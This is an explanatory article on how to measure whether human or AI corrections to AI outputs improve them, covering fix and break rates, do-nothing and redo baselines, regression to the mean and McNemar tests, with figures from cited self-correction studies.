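# Measuring whether a correction to an AI output helped, and how it failed

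## What counts as a correction, and the ways it can fail

A correction is a change that a person or a model makes to an AI system's output to remove a fault. For example, demand planners raise or lower software's sales forecasts, programmers patch generated code before they merge it, and translators rework machine translations. Some systems also pass a draft to a second model, or back to the same one, for review.

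Organisations rely on corrections to catch an AI system's mistakes, and much of what people call human oversight of AI consists of making them. But a correction can leave an output no better, or make it worse, and a corrector who changes a lot may look diligent even when the changes don't help. Measuring a correction's effect requires comparing the output before and after it with a standard independent of both.

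### The parts of a correction

Suppose forecasting software predicts that a shop will sell 100 units in March. A planner changes the figure to 110, and the shop sells 120. The software's 100 is the base output, meaning what the AI system produced before anyone changed it. The planner is the corrector, and 110 is the corrected output. The 120 is the standard used to score both versions. For a program, the standard is usually a suite of tests. For a translation, it may be a reference text or a judge's opinion.

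Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out what a fair before-and-after comparison requires. The comparison must use the same tasks before and after the correction. A company that compares its raw spring forecasts with its adjusted autumn ones cannot tell which forecasts the planners improved. The same rule must decide success both times. The rule can be matching a single right answer, passing tests or satisfying a fixed constraint, as long as other people can check it. The comparison also has to specify the operation, which for a model means its name, instruction and settings. Changing the instruction makes it a different operation, and giving the model an error message to read may change the results even if the instruction stays the same. A measured result therefore applies to a corrector doing a particular job with particular information, and may not hold for the same corrector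 elsewhere.

The data should also include decisions to leave an output unchanged, because a log of only edited outputs omits any output whose faults everyone missed.

### Noticing, locating, repairing

Correcting something takes three steps. The corrector notices that something is wrong, locates the fault, and puts something better in its place. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, defines each step as a task of its own, for mathematics problems that a model solves line by line:

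- Noticing: given a problem and a solution, decide whether the solution is correct.
- Locating: given a solution that is wrong, name the step where the first error occurs.
- Repairing: given the wrong solution, with or without the location of the error, produce a solution whose final answer matches the known one.

Papers use different terms for the steps of correcting an error. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) names three steps, which are verification, localization and correction. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) names two, correction and "mistake finding", which covers both noticing and locating an error.

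Researchers can test one step of a correction alone by doing the other steps for the model. In one of Samanta and colleagues' set-ups, an oracle (a checker with the answer key) identifies the wrong solutions, and only those go forward. The model then has to find the first bad step in the solution. The software cuts the solution back to the step before that one, and the model continues from there. Tyen and colleagues also give the model the location of the error, which leaves only the repair to test.

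When checking work for faults, a corrector may miss a real one or see one where there is none. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, call the second mistake "bug hallucination" when a model edits a program that was already correct. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the agent receives an issue that is already resolved and should leave the code alone. The opposite mistake in this setting is to leave alone code that is only partly fixed.

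In a failure to locate, the corrector knows the output is wrong but changes the wrong part. For example, someone sees that an invoice total is wrong and rewrites the tax line when the error was in the shipping line, so the invoice may now have two errors. A corrector can also find the right line but enter the wrong amount.

The final output often does not show which part of the correction failed. If a faulty answer comes back unchanged, the corrector may not have detected an error, or it may have detected one but failed to locate it. The second case can occur in the system that Samanta and colleagues built, which stops when the model cannot find a bad step. A correct answer also does not show that the model found the error, because it may have solved the problem again from scratch.

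### Wrong direction, too far, not far enough

A wrong-direction correction changes the output in the opposite direction from the one needed. An overcorrection goes further than needed or edits parts that were sound. An undercorrection goes in the right direction but leaves part of the fault in place. The extreme case is making no change to a faulty output.

For examples, take the forecast of 100 against sales of 120 again, together with a program and a sentence that each have two faults. The program belongs to a shop that gives 10 percent off orders of 100 dollars or more:

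```
if total > 100:
    total = total * 0.95
return round(total, 2)
```

It misses orders of exactly 100 dollars, and it takes off 5 percent instead of 10. The last line, which rounds to the cent, is fine. The sentence is "Yesterday she walk home with two friend."

| | Number | Program | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 90 | Changes `>` to `<`, so that a 50-dollar order, which the program used to charge correctly, gets a discount | "Yesterday she will walk home with two friend." |
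| Overcorrection | 130 | Repairs both faults and also replaces the rounding line with a new currency routine | "Yesterday she strolled back home with two close friends." |
| Undercorrection | 110 | Repairs the threshold and leaves the discount at 5 percent | "Yesterday she walked home with two friend." |

The three terms are exact only for the number. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, define them by comparing the adjustment with the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Here the forecast needed a change of +20, so a change of −10 has the wrong sign, +10 is too small and +30 is too large. Classifying these changes requires no judgement. Dividing the change made by the change needed gives the correction ratio, β, which expresses both direction and size.

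Programs and sentences have no such line. Swapping `>` for `<` looks like a reversal, but a corrector could also have made the discount depend on the day of the week, which would be just as wrong without being the opposite of anything. For code and other right-or-wrong tasks, the nearest equivalent to a wrong-direction correction is a break, a change that turns something right into something wrong.

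Overcorrection in code also needs a substitute, usually the smallest repair that works. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) defines a minimal correction as the smallest set of line edits that makes the program pass its tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, define over-editing as a working repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. They know the minimal fix because they damage a correct program in one or two places and use the reversal of that damage as the benchmark. Bugs that occur naturally have no minimal fix known in advance. The definition also doesn't suit tasks whose purpose is a broad rewrite, so Zhu and colleagues exclude refactoring and new features.

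For sentences, the substitute is a reference, which is a version that a person has corrected. *CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares a system's version of a sentence with the reference piece by piece. If both changed a piece in the same way, the system scores a hit. If they changed it differently, the edit is a wrong-correction. If only the reference changed it, the system undercorrected, and if only the system did, it overcorrected. "Will walk" is a wrong-correction because it puts the wrong words in the right place. "Did walk" is also a wrong-correction if the only reference has "walked", although "did walk" is good English. "Wrong" here means a mismatch with the reference at a place that needed repair, and doesn't mean "opposite".

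These substitutes classify the same behaviour differently. If a corrector damages a sound part of a program and a test now fails, that counts as a break. Ye and colleagues would classify similar damage to a sentence as overcorrection, because the reference left that part unchanged. It would be a mistake to read overcorrection rates for grammar and for forecasts as measuring the same thing.

### How it failed, and whether it helped

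The planner who moved the forecast from 100 to 130 overcorrected but still improved it, reducing the error from 20 units to 10. Moving it to 150 would also have been an overcorrection, but a harmful one, with an error of 30 units. Knowing that a change was an overcorrection is therefore not enough to judge whether it was worth making. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the general pattern for numbers. An adjustment in the wrong direction always makes the forecast less accurate, an undershoot always makes it more accurate, and an overshoot can do either.

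They also distinguish between a damaging adjustment and a large remaining error, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, the planner raises it to 150 and the shop sells 300. The final forecast is still 150 units too low, but the adjustment helped because it cut the error by 50 units.

The type of failed correction relates to its effect differently for programs than for numbers. An overcorrected number is never exactly right, but an over-edited program can pass every test. The extra edits still give the reviewer more lines to read, and may later expose a user to behaviour that no test covered. Undercorrection also has different effects. Making half of the needed adjustment to a forecast always improves it, but a program with one of its two bugs fixed may fail its test suite just as it did before. A pass-or-fail standard would then give the repair no credit, though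 a programmer who continues the work might well find it useful.

### Edits and whole outputs

One revision can contain both good and bad edits. Suppose a corrector makes three edits to the discount program: changing the threshold to "100 or more", changing the discount to 10 percent, and making the last line round to whole dollars. The first two are the repairs the program needed, but the rounding puts many prices off by some cents, so the program still fails its tests. A score for the whole output would show no improvement, even though undoing the rounding would leave a working program. Scoring each edit separately would distinguish the two repairs from the unneeded change.

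Edit-level scoring therefore uses two figures. Edit precision is the share of the corrector's edits that were needed, here two of three. Edit recall is the share of the needed edits that the corrector made, here two of two.

Whole-output scores can also make a revision look better than it is. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* points out that evaluating by tests alone gives the same credit to a targeted repair, a complete rewrite, and a program with the expected outputs hardcoded.

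A single edit is hard to score because its effect can depend on other edits. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* takes the program with every other fault correctly repaired, inserts only the corrector's edit for the fault in question, and runs the tests. This works when the faults are independent, so that repairing one neither creates nor removes the need for an edit elsewhere. Many edits don't meet that condition. For example, renaming a function requires changing both its definition and the calls to it, and either change alone breaks the program. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) describe the same problem for grammar in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*. Changing "law's" to "of the law" takes a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Their annotators label the two edits separately but count them as effective only if both are present.

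Good edits also don't always add up to a good output. Kobayashi and colleagues give an example from an essay on hereditary disease, in which a student garbled a question about whether to keep a diagnosis secret or tell one's relatives. One system produced "Does someone who suffers from this disease keep it a secret from their relatives?" This version tied for first place when annotators marked the individual edits, but came last when they ranked whole sentences in context. Each change is defensible as grammar, but together they remove the choice the student was apparently writing about and leave an odd question about people's habits.

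Tyen and colleagues note that a chain of reasoning steps can contain a logical mistake and still arrive at the correct answer. In that case, a score based only on final answers is the same whether or not the corrector repairs the bad step. Anyone measuring such corrections has to decide beforehand whether to judge the answer or the steps.

### Why a verdict is not a correction

A reviewer who writes "this is wrong" and hands the work back has judged the output without changing it. Suppose four out of ten answers are wrong. A judge who rejects exactly those four has made no mistakes, but the set still contains four wrong answers. A judge who rejects all ten also catches every wrong answer, but wrongly rejects six right ones and still leaves the set unchanged.

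Reitich explains why corrections and verdicts need different scores. To measure a correction, one records whether the output was right before and after it. To measure a verdict, one records whether the answer is right and whether the judge called it right. Comparing the verdict records gives a classifier's error rates, which are how often the judge rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Although both kinds of result fit in a two-by-two table, these error rates are different from fix and break rates, which are the share of wrong outputs that a corrector puts right and the share of right outputs that it spoils.

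A verdict becomes part of a correction once somebody acts on it. Samanta and colleagues use it as a gate. An answer that passes leaves the process, and one that fails goes on to the locating step. A false alarm means that a sound answer may be rewritten, while a missed fault remains in the answer when the process ends.

A critique falls between a verdict and a correction. A critic, meaning a model that points out faults in another output, may say where the fault is and what kind it is, and leave the repair to someone else. *RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by its effect on the refined solution, because solutions have an answer key and critiques do not. The score therefore depends partly on whoever does the refining. A weak reviser may fail to use a precise critique, and a strong one may succeed with a vague critique. *CriticBench* (2024) treats critique and correction as separate abilities,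 so it can identify a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones but cannot repair the wrong ones.

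## What the corrected output should be compared with

Measuring whether corrections helped requires scoring the AI system's answer to each question both before and after review, under the same rule. Without the earlier scores, the effect of the review is unknown. If 67 percent of the answers are right after review, the reviewers may have raised the figure from 50 percent or lowered it from 80.

Pairing results by question also makes the estimate more precise. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, calculates that comparing results on different questions would make the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide.

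Even when the same scoring rule is applied to both versions, it can favour one for an irrelevant reason. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, describe two tests of Google's Gemma 4 model in which 37 to 41 percent of first attempts ended with the answer in the expected box, compared with 98 to 100 percent after revision. The revising method beat fresh attempts by 7.0 to 14.5 points, and the researchers attribute the advantage to formatting. A test of whether revision improves reasoning should therefore use a script to repair the format of both versions before scoring.

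### The draft left alone and the fresh start

The do-nothing baseline is the score of the unchanged base output. Comparing the corrected output's score with it shows whether the correction improved the base output. The redo baseline is the score of a fresh attempt made with similar effort and without seeing the base output. Comparing the corrected output's score with this baseline shows whether correcting the base output was a better use of the effort than starting again.

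An experiment by Reitich shows why a study needs both. Two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone. Each then solved them again with the other's worked solution in view. If we treat the worked solution as the draft and the second model as the corrector, the percentages of right answers are:

| Draft by | Corrector | Do-nothing baseline | Redo baseline | Corrected output |
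|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Llama | 34.6 | 83.8 | 67.4 |
| Llama | Mistral | 83.8 | 34.6 | 85.2 |

Llama nearly doubled the accuracy of Mistral's drafts, but it would have done better still without looking at them. Mistral did 50 points better with Llama's drafts than alone, though almost all of that accuracy was already in the drafts, and Mistral added 1.4 points. Either result could pass for a triumph if a study reported only the lower baseline. (Reitich asked the second model to solve the problem, not to repair the draft, so a request for repairs might have produced different figures.)

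For a human corrector, comparable effort usually means equal working time. The redo baseline for a demand planner is a forecast that a planner makes in the same number of minutes without seeing the software's figure. It should come from a different planner, or from the same planner before they see the figure, because they can't forget it afterwards.

### Revising against trying again

A model that criticises and rewrites its answer produces much more text than one that answers once. Extra computation alone can raise accuracy, for example when the model answers a question several times and software picks the most common answer. A gain over a single attempt therefore doesn't show that the criticism caused the improvement.

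Mirzaei tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. One of the methods was Self-Refine, in which the model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times. Mirzaei counted every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generated, including the critiques. For comparison, the model produced 16 independent solutions to each question. Mirzaei drew repeatedly from these solutions to measure the accuracy of majority voting at different token counts, and used the value at Self-Refine's average token count.

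For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the results were:

| | Average tokens per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 543 | 66.7% |
| Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7% |
| Majority vote at Self-Refine's cost | 2,627 | 73.0% |

A single plain attempt stands in for the uncorrected draft, which is the do-nothing baseline. Self-Refine scored exactly the same as this baseline in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. It scored lower in all six than the redo baseline, a vote using the same amount of compute, with a gap of 6.3 points (95 percent interval 2.0 to 11.1). These scores don't show whether the model rarely changed an answer or fixed as many answers as it broke.

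The evidence for the 6.3-point loss is weaker than the interval suggests. Some solutions hit a length limit before reaching an answer, which hurts a single chain of revisions more than a vote. Among the 109 questions that every method answered, the loss was 4.5 points and no longer statistically significant. Mirzaei also made 36 comparisons, and the 6.3-point loss is not statistically significant after correcting for that number. The consistent direction of the results across settings is more persuasive than any single result, but it comes from small models and from mathematics. A majority vote also needs answers that software can match, so it has no direct equivalent for essays or summaries.

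The computing budget matters in these comparisons. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives every sampling method eight attempts, but the proposed method then puts each attempt through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, which takes 13 model calls per attempt instead of one. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, it scored 47.2 percent on OlympiadBench, against 39.5 percent for a majority vote over eight plain attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they held the number of samples equal but not the computation.

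Their later paper, *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, does give revision and majority voting equal computation. Its method revises a solution until a revision reproduces it exactly, then spends the remaining budget on a new attempt. It tied with majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks, and voting scored up to 7.3 points higher on the other two, OlympiadBench and AIME25. The revision procedure differs from the earlier paper's, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal. Across models and benchmarks, revision tended to do well where it corrected more wrong answers than it introduced, and voting was ahead by 8.7 points on average where revision introduced more than it corrected.

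Whether two methods use comparable resources also depends on which resource is scarce. With equal computation on one group of problems, Bilal and colleagues' method took a median of 78.5 seconds to produce an answer, while voting took 176.5 seconds for the same accuracy. When they instead limited the number of sequential steps, voting reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation.

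*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that a second pass without outside feedback improved on the initial answers for most of the models and types of task it covers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found a rise from 17.4 to 43.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. But 17.4 percent is very low. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 72 percent on Mirzaei's sample of the same benchmark when it wrote out its reasoning. A fresh attempt with more room to reason might have matched or beaten Llama's revised answers, and only a redo baseline could test that.

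Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch on a four-option mathematics task. They found no statistically significant difference for four of five models, and the fifth did slightly worse when revising. People who took a second look at the same task improved from 83 to 88 percent on average. Because this compares their revisions only with their own first answers, it shows that revising was better than doing nothing, but not how a second group of people answering from scratch would have done.

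### When only the suspicious outputs get corrected

Most organisations send a corrector only the outputs that look worst. Those outputs tend to score better the second time, whatever the corrector does, because of regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that whenever two paired measurements are imperfectly correlated, an extreme first value tends to come with a less extreme second one.

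Suppose 100 summaries all deserve a score of 70, but the judge gives each one either 60 or 80 at random, with equal chances. About 50 summaries get a 60, and a manager sends those to an editor, who returns them unchanged. The judge scores them again and gives about half of them 60 and half 80. Their average rises from 60 to 70, so the editor appears to have added 10 points.

Noise in a system's answers, unlike noise in the scores, can lead to real improvement when the system tries again. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of getting any question right on each try, and it gets 30 out of 100 wrong. If a checker with the answer key sends back those 30, the model will get about 21 of them right on a fresh attempt. Any advice the checker attached deserves no credit for this improvement, since the model would have done as well without it. In practice, the model would get fewer than 21 right,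 because the questions it gets wrong are often the harder ones.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes an experiment with this difficulty. A panel of models looked for defects in 1,920 solutions and flagged 877, of which 372 had wrong answers and 505 had right ones. Retrying with full feedback fixed 181 of the wrong answers and broke 18 of the right ones. The experiment had no blind retry (a second attempt without the feedback), so the gain includes whatever a second attempt would have achieved anyway. It does support the narrower conclusion that the extra detail in the full feedback probably helped. Retrying with only the locations of the suspect steps fixed 146 wrong answers and broke 27 right ones among the same 877 solutions, and both conditions included a second attempt.

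Telling a corrector that an answer is wrong helps it, because on a four-option question a random guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time. Tao and colleagues told their models only that the answer was wrong. Mistral-Large then fixed 17.1 percent of its wrong answers and Llama-3.1-405B fixed 16.8 percent, about half of what guessing would achieve. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, fixed 41.3 percent. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) uses a bare retry as a baseline for small models, telling them that the last answer was wrong and asking for another. Accuracy rose by 2.45 percent on average, partly because the models had fewer options left to choose from.

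Choosing corrections by their second score causes a similar error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite their own instructions and kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher on a small test set, so some rewrites were kept because of luck. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions the loop had never used, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. Anyone who keeps only the corrections that score well needs new test items to measure how good they are.

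### Random samples and random withholding

One remedy is to send the corrector a random sample of all outputs, including those that look fine. This gives fix and break rates for all outputs, including faulty ones that nobody flagged.

The other method is to keep flagging suspicious outputs but randomly withhold the correction from some of them. In the example of the erratic judge, the manager could send a random 25 of the 50 low-scoring summaries to the editor and set the other 25 aside. When the judge scores all 50 again, both groups will average about 70, so the comparison will show no gain from the editing instead of the apparent 10 points. If the editor had improved each summary by 4 points, the edited group would average about 74 and the other group about 70, and the difference between them would correctly measure the improvement.

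Comparing outcomes before and after an intervention can greatly overstate its effect, as a medical trial shows. A programme in Camden, New Jersey, gave extra support to patients with very high use of health care. According to *Health Care Hotspotting*, comparing the six months before and after enrolment suggested that the programme had cut admissions by 38 percentage points. But the researchers had chosen at random which eligible patients would take part, and admissions fell similarly among the rest. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of patients in the programme were readmitted, compared with 61.7 percent of those outside it.

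Withholding corrections is risky when the flagged faults could hurt someone. A hospital can't leave a known dosing error in place just to estimate the effect of correcting it, but it could randomise among borderline flags, or randomise which low-risk outputs get a review at all. Often there's no need to withhold corrections. A retailer that logs both the software's forecast and the planner's can score both against the same sales, as long as the choice of forecast doesn't affect what sells or what the retailer can observe.

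### What the judge and the corrector have seen

A standard can favour the corrected version if its author has read that version. Suppose a draft translation says "the meeting was put off", and an editor changes it to "the meeting was postponed". A second translator, writing a reference after reading the edited text, also chooses "postponed". A program that compares wording will count the draft as faulty and the edit as needed, although both versions were fine. The same thing happens when a programmer who has seen a patch writes tests that check for its particular behaviour. A reference made by lightly editing the draft has the opposite bias, since it makes leaving the draft alone look better than it was.

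It is safest to set the standard before anyone makes a correction, and Reitich specifies the success rule in advance for this kind of comparison. If the standard is a person's judgement, the judge should see the draft and the corrected version in random order, without knowing which is which.

The draft can also influence the corrector through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first. Anchoring would explain part of what happened to Llama in Reitich's experiment. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama failed 114 of the 419 problems it had solved alone and solved 32 of the 81 it had missed.

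A measured fix rate may also depend on whether the draft appears to be the model's own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct errors in their own outputs but corrected identical errors that appeared to come from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5 percent. A study should therefore state how it presented the draft to the model.

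Anchoring makes a small number of edits hard to interpret, because the draft may have been good or the reviewer may have accepted too much of it. One way to tell these apart is to have reviewers write their own answers to a random subset of tasks before they see the draft. If those answers are better than the versions they later produce with the draft in view, the draft is making their work worse.

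### Testing fixes against breaks

With paired right-or-wrong results, only the items that changed bear on whether the correction helped or hurt. McNemar's test asks whether the split between fixes and breaks is more lopsided than fair coin tosses would produce. With F fixes and B breaks, the statistic is

z = (F − B) / √(F + B)

and a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

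Zhang reports that when Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, it corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones. If both kinds of change were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.03 (the p-value for z = (122 − 159)/√281 = −2.21).

The estimated effect should come with a confidence interval. Let n be the number of items, d = (F − B)/n the net change, and q = (F + B)/n the share that changed. Hu and Tang give the variance of the net change as (q − d²)/n, and its square root is the standard error. Here d is −1.13 percentage points, q is 8.59 percent and the standard error is 0.51 points. The 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of d, runs from −2.1 to −0.1 points, so revision probably did harm, though perhaps very little.

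When few items change, the z formula is only approximate, and the coin-toss probabilities are easy to calculate directly. With 7 fixes and 1 break, for example, 9 of the 256 possible results of eight tosses have at most one break. Doubling 9/256 to allow for a split in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 0.070. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this exact test too cautious. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 8/256) from the exact p-value, giving 0.039. They calculated exact false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, and the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5 percent.

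Two studies can report the same net gain on very different evidence. Imagine two correctors that each worked on 1,000 answers and left 20 more of them right than before:

| | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector A | 20 | 0 | 2.0 points | 4.47 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Corrector B | 260 | 240 | 2.0 points | 0.89 | −2.4 to 6.4 |

Corrector A almost certainly helps. Corrector B changed the status of half the answers, and its gain could easily be chance.

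Published totals can leave it unclear how many wrong answers a correction fixed and how many right answers it broke. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on 200 word problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Reitich points out that the fall could be anything from no fixes and 8 breaks to 9 fixes and 17 breaks. The mid-p value is 0.004 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence of harm is without the individual results.

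A net change of zero is just as ambiguous. In Zhang's data, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after revision, with no fixes and no breaks. The software kept the original answer unless the model's output clearly indicated a change, which it never did for the 1,301 questions with usable answers. The result therefore doesn't show how good OLMo's revisions would have been. Phi-4-reasoning-plus did change answers on the same questions, with 27 fixes and 31 breaks, for a net loss of 4.

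The same test works against the redo baseline, with the items that only the correction got right and the items that only the fresh attempt got right counted in place of fixes and breaks. Both uses require the items to be independent, which they aren't if many of them are attempts at the same problem. The 1,920 solutions in *Reasoning Jury* came from 30 problems with 64 attempts each, so treating each solution as separate evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random redraws of the data. Here each redraw should sample whole problems, with all their attempts, rather than single solutions.

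## Right-or-wrong answers: counting fixes and breaks

Comparing the number of fixes with the number of breaks shows whether a correction raised or lowered accuracy on one set of answers. The counts alone don't show how reliable the corrector is, because ten breaks are a small loss among 1,000 right answers and a large one among 20. The fix rate therefore divides fixes by the number of answers that were wrong before correction, and the break rate divides breaks by the number that were right.

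### The four outcomes

An answer can be right or wrong before a correction and right or wrong after it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table gives Reitich's counts for Llama 3.2 from the experiment in which Llama and Mistral exchanged worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. The "before" answer is the one Llama gave alone, not Mistral's draft, so a fix is a problem that Llama got wrong alone and right after seeing Mistral's solution.

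| | Right with help | Wrong with help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 305 | 114 (breaks) | 419 |
| Wrong alone | 32 (fixes) | 49 | 81 |

The fix rate is 39.5 percent (32/81), and the break rate is 27.2 percent (114/419). When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed 263 of the 327 problems it had missed alone (80.4 percent) and broke 10 of the 173 it had solved (5.8 percent).

Some papers divide fixes and breaks by the total number of answers instead, which can make breaks look rare. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 8.5 percent of its answers from right to wrong on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. But only 11 percent of its answers were right at first, so the break rate was 77 percent. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a second guess would often be wrong.

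### How high the fix rate must be

Let p be the initial accuracy, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Of N answers, (1 − p)N start wrong, and the corrector fixes a share f of them. The other pN start right, and it breaks a share b of them. Subtracting breaks from fixes and dividing by N gives

change in accuracy = (1 − p)·f − p·b

For Llama this is 0.162 × 0.395 − 0.838 × 0.272 = −0.164, a loss of 16.4 points, which matches (32 − 114)/500. The formula is exact for the answers used to calculate the rates, but applying those rates to new answers gives a prediction.

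A correction raises accuracy when the change is positive, which means

f > p/(1 − p) · b

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent, so a corrector that helps a less accurate system can harm a more accurate one.

Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own answer, shows the size of this effect. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the method fixed 17.3 percent of wrong answers and broke 4.5 percent of right ones, across 680 attempts at mathematics problems by four models. The first row below is the measured result, and the others apply the same rates to higher starting accuracies.

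| Starting accuracy | Right answers per wrong one | Fix rate needed to break even | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.2% | 0.73 | 3.3% | +8.1 points |
| 75% | 3 | 13.5% | +1.0 points |
| 95% | 19 | 85.5% | −3.4 points |

At 95 percent accuracy, no fix rate can make up for a break rate above 1/19, or 5.3 percent. In the arithmetic experiment, Llama broke 114 correct answers and had only 81 wrong ones to fix, so its accuracy would have fallen even if it had fixed them all.

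Real rates change as accuracy rises, partly because a better system's remaining errors are harder. Li found that DeepSeek, which solved 94 percent of the problems unaided, fixed only 16.7 percent of its errors, while GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8 percent and Claude 29.1 percent. Each model was correcting its own errors, and DeepSeek's were the few problems it had failed to solve, so the result isn't necessarily the paradox Li calls it. A fair comparison would have every model correct the same wrong answers. DeepSeek's low fix rate still matters in practice, because at 94 percent accuracy, breaking about 1 percent of its right answers would cancel out its fixes.

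Reitich tested how well measured rates of fixes and breaks predict results on new problems, using Mistral with Llama's help on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. Rates from two samples predicted accuracy on a third to within 0.8 points on average when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the test consisted of a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. An organisation that expects its mix of easy and hard cases to change should therefore measure the rates separately for each group, provided each group has enough right and wrong answers to count.

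### What totals leave open

Before-and-after totals can give very little information about the fix and break rates. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 result, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, and the totals are consistent with it fixing any number of them, so its fix rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The break rate has a narrower range, from 4.2 percent (8 of 191) to 8.9 percent (17 of 191).

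Sometimes we can infer the missing information from the procedure. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 revised only the answers that an answer key marked as wrong, and the total rose to 195. This version couldn't break any correct answers, so Reitich concludes that GPT-4 made exactly four fixes, a fix rate of 44 percent.

The same calculation works for newer models. Tao and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on MalAlgoQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent on a second pass. Its break rate must have been between 0.4 percent (if it fixed nothing) and 3.8 percent (if it fixed every error). GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2 to 83.1 percent. Because it had more errors to fix, the possible range for its break rate is wider, from 1.3 to 20 percent.

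### Revision by 29 open models

Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without new information. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

High starting accuracy may explain part of the BoolQ result, since all but one model began above 77.8 percent. It can't explain all of it, because most models also began above 80 percent on Corr2Cause, where revision usually didn't hurt.

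Two of Zhang's cases show how misleading it can be to judge a correction by one rate:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Fix rate | 35.0% (381 of 1,089) | 35.0% (122 of 349) |
| Break rate | 19.1% (44 of 230) | 5.4% (159 of 2,921) |
| Fix rate needed to break even | 4.0% | 45.6% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

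Both models fixed 35 percent of their wrong answers. The smaller model also broke almost a fifth of its right answers, which would matter to anyone relying on them. That was more than three times the larger model's rate, but the smaller model still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose.

Some apparent breaks may be formatting failures. Devstral-2-123B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 91.4 to 30.5 percent. Random guessing would get about half right, so the model must either have reversed many right answers or have written answers that the software couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong. Reporting unreadable answers separately would show how many of the breaks were formatting failures.

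The wording of the request also affects the rates. Zhang tested 11 models with five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Each test started from the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, and fell least under a neutral request to double-check. Forceful requests to switch added more breaks than fixes. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so small differences between similar instructions may be due to chance.

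Changing what the corrector sees can change both the fix rate and the break rate while barely changing accuracy. In another of Reitich's experiments, Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers that Llama had written to each of 200 word problems. Qwen chose Llama's original answer 79 percent of the time when it was listed first, but only 28 percent of the time after Reitich shuffled the order. The estimated fix rate rose from 25.5 to 34.9 percent and the break rate from 1.7 to 8.4 percent, but accuracy fell only from 79.5 to 77.0 percent. On these figures, the break rate was low before the shuffle in large part because Qwen preferred whichever answer was listed first.

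### Choosing which answers to revise

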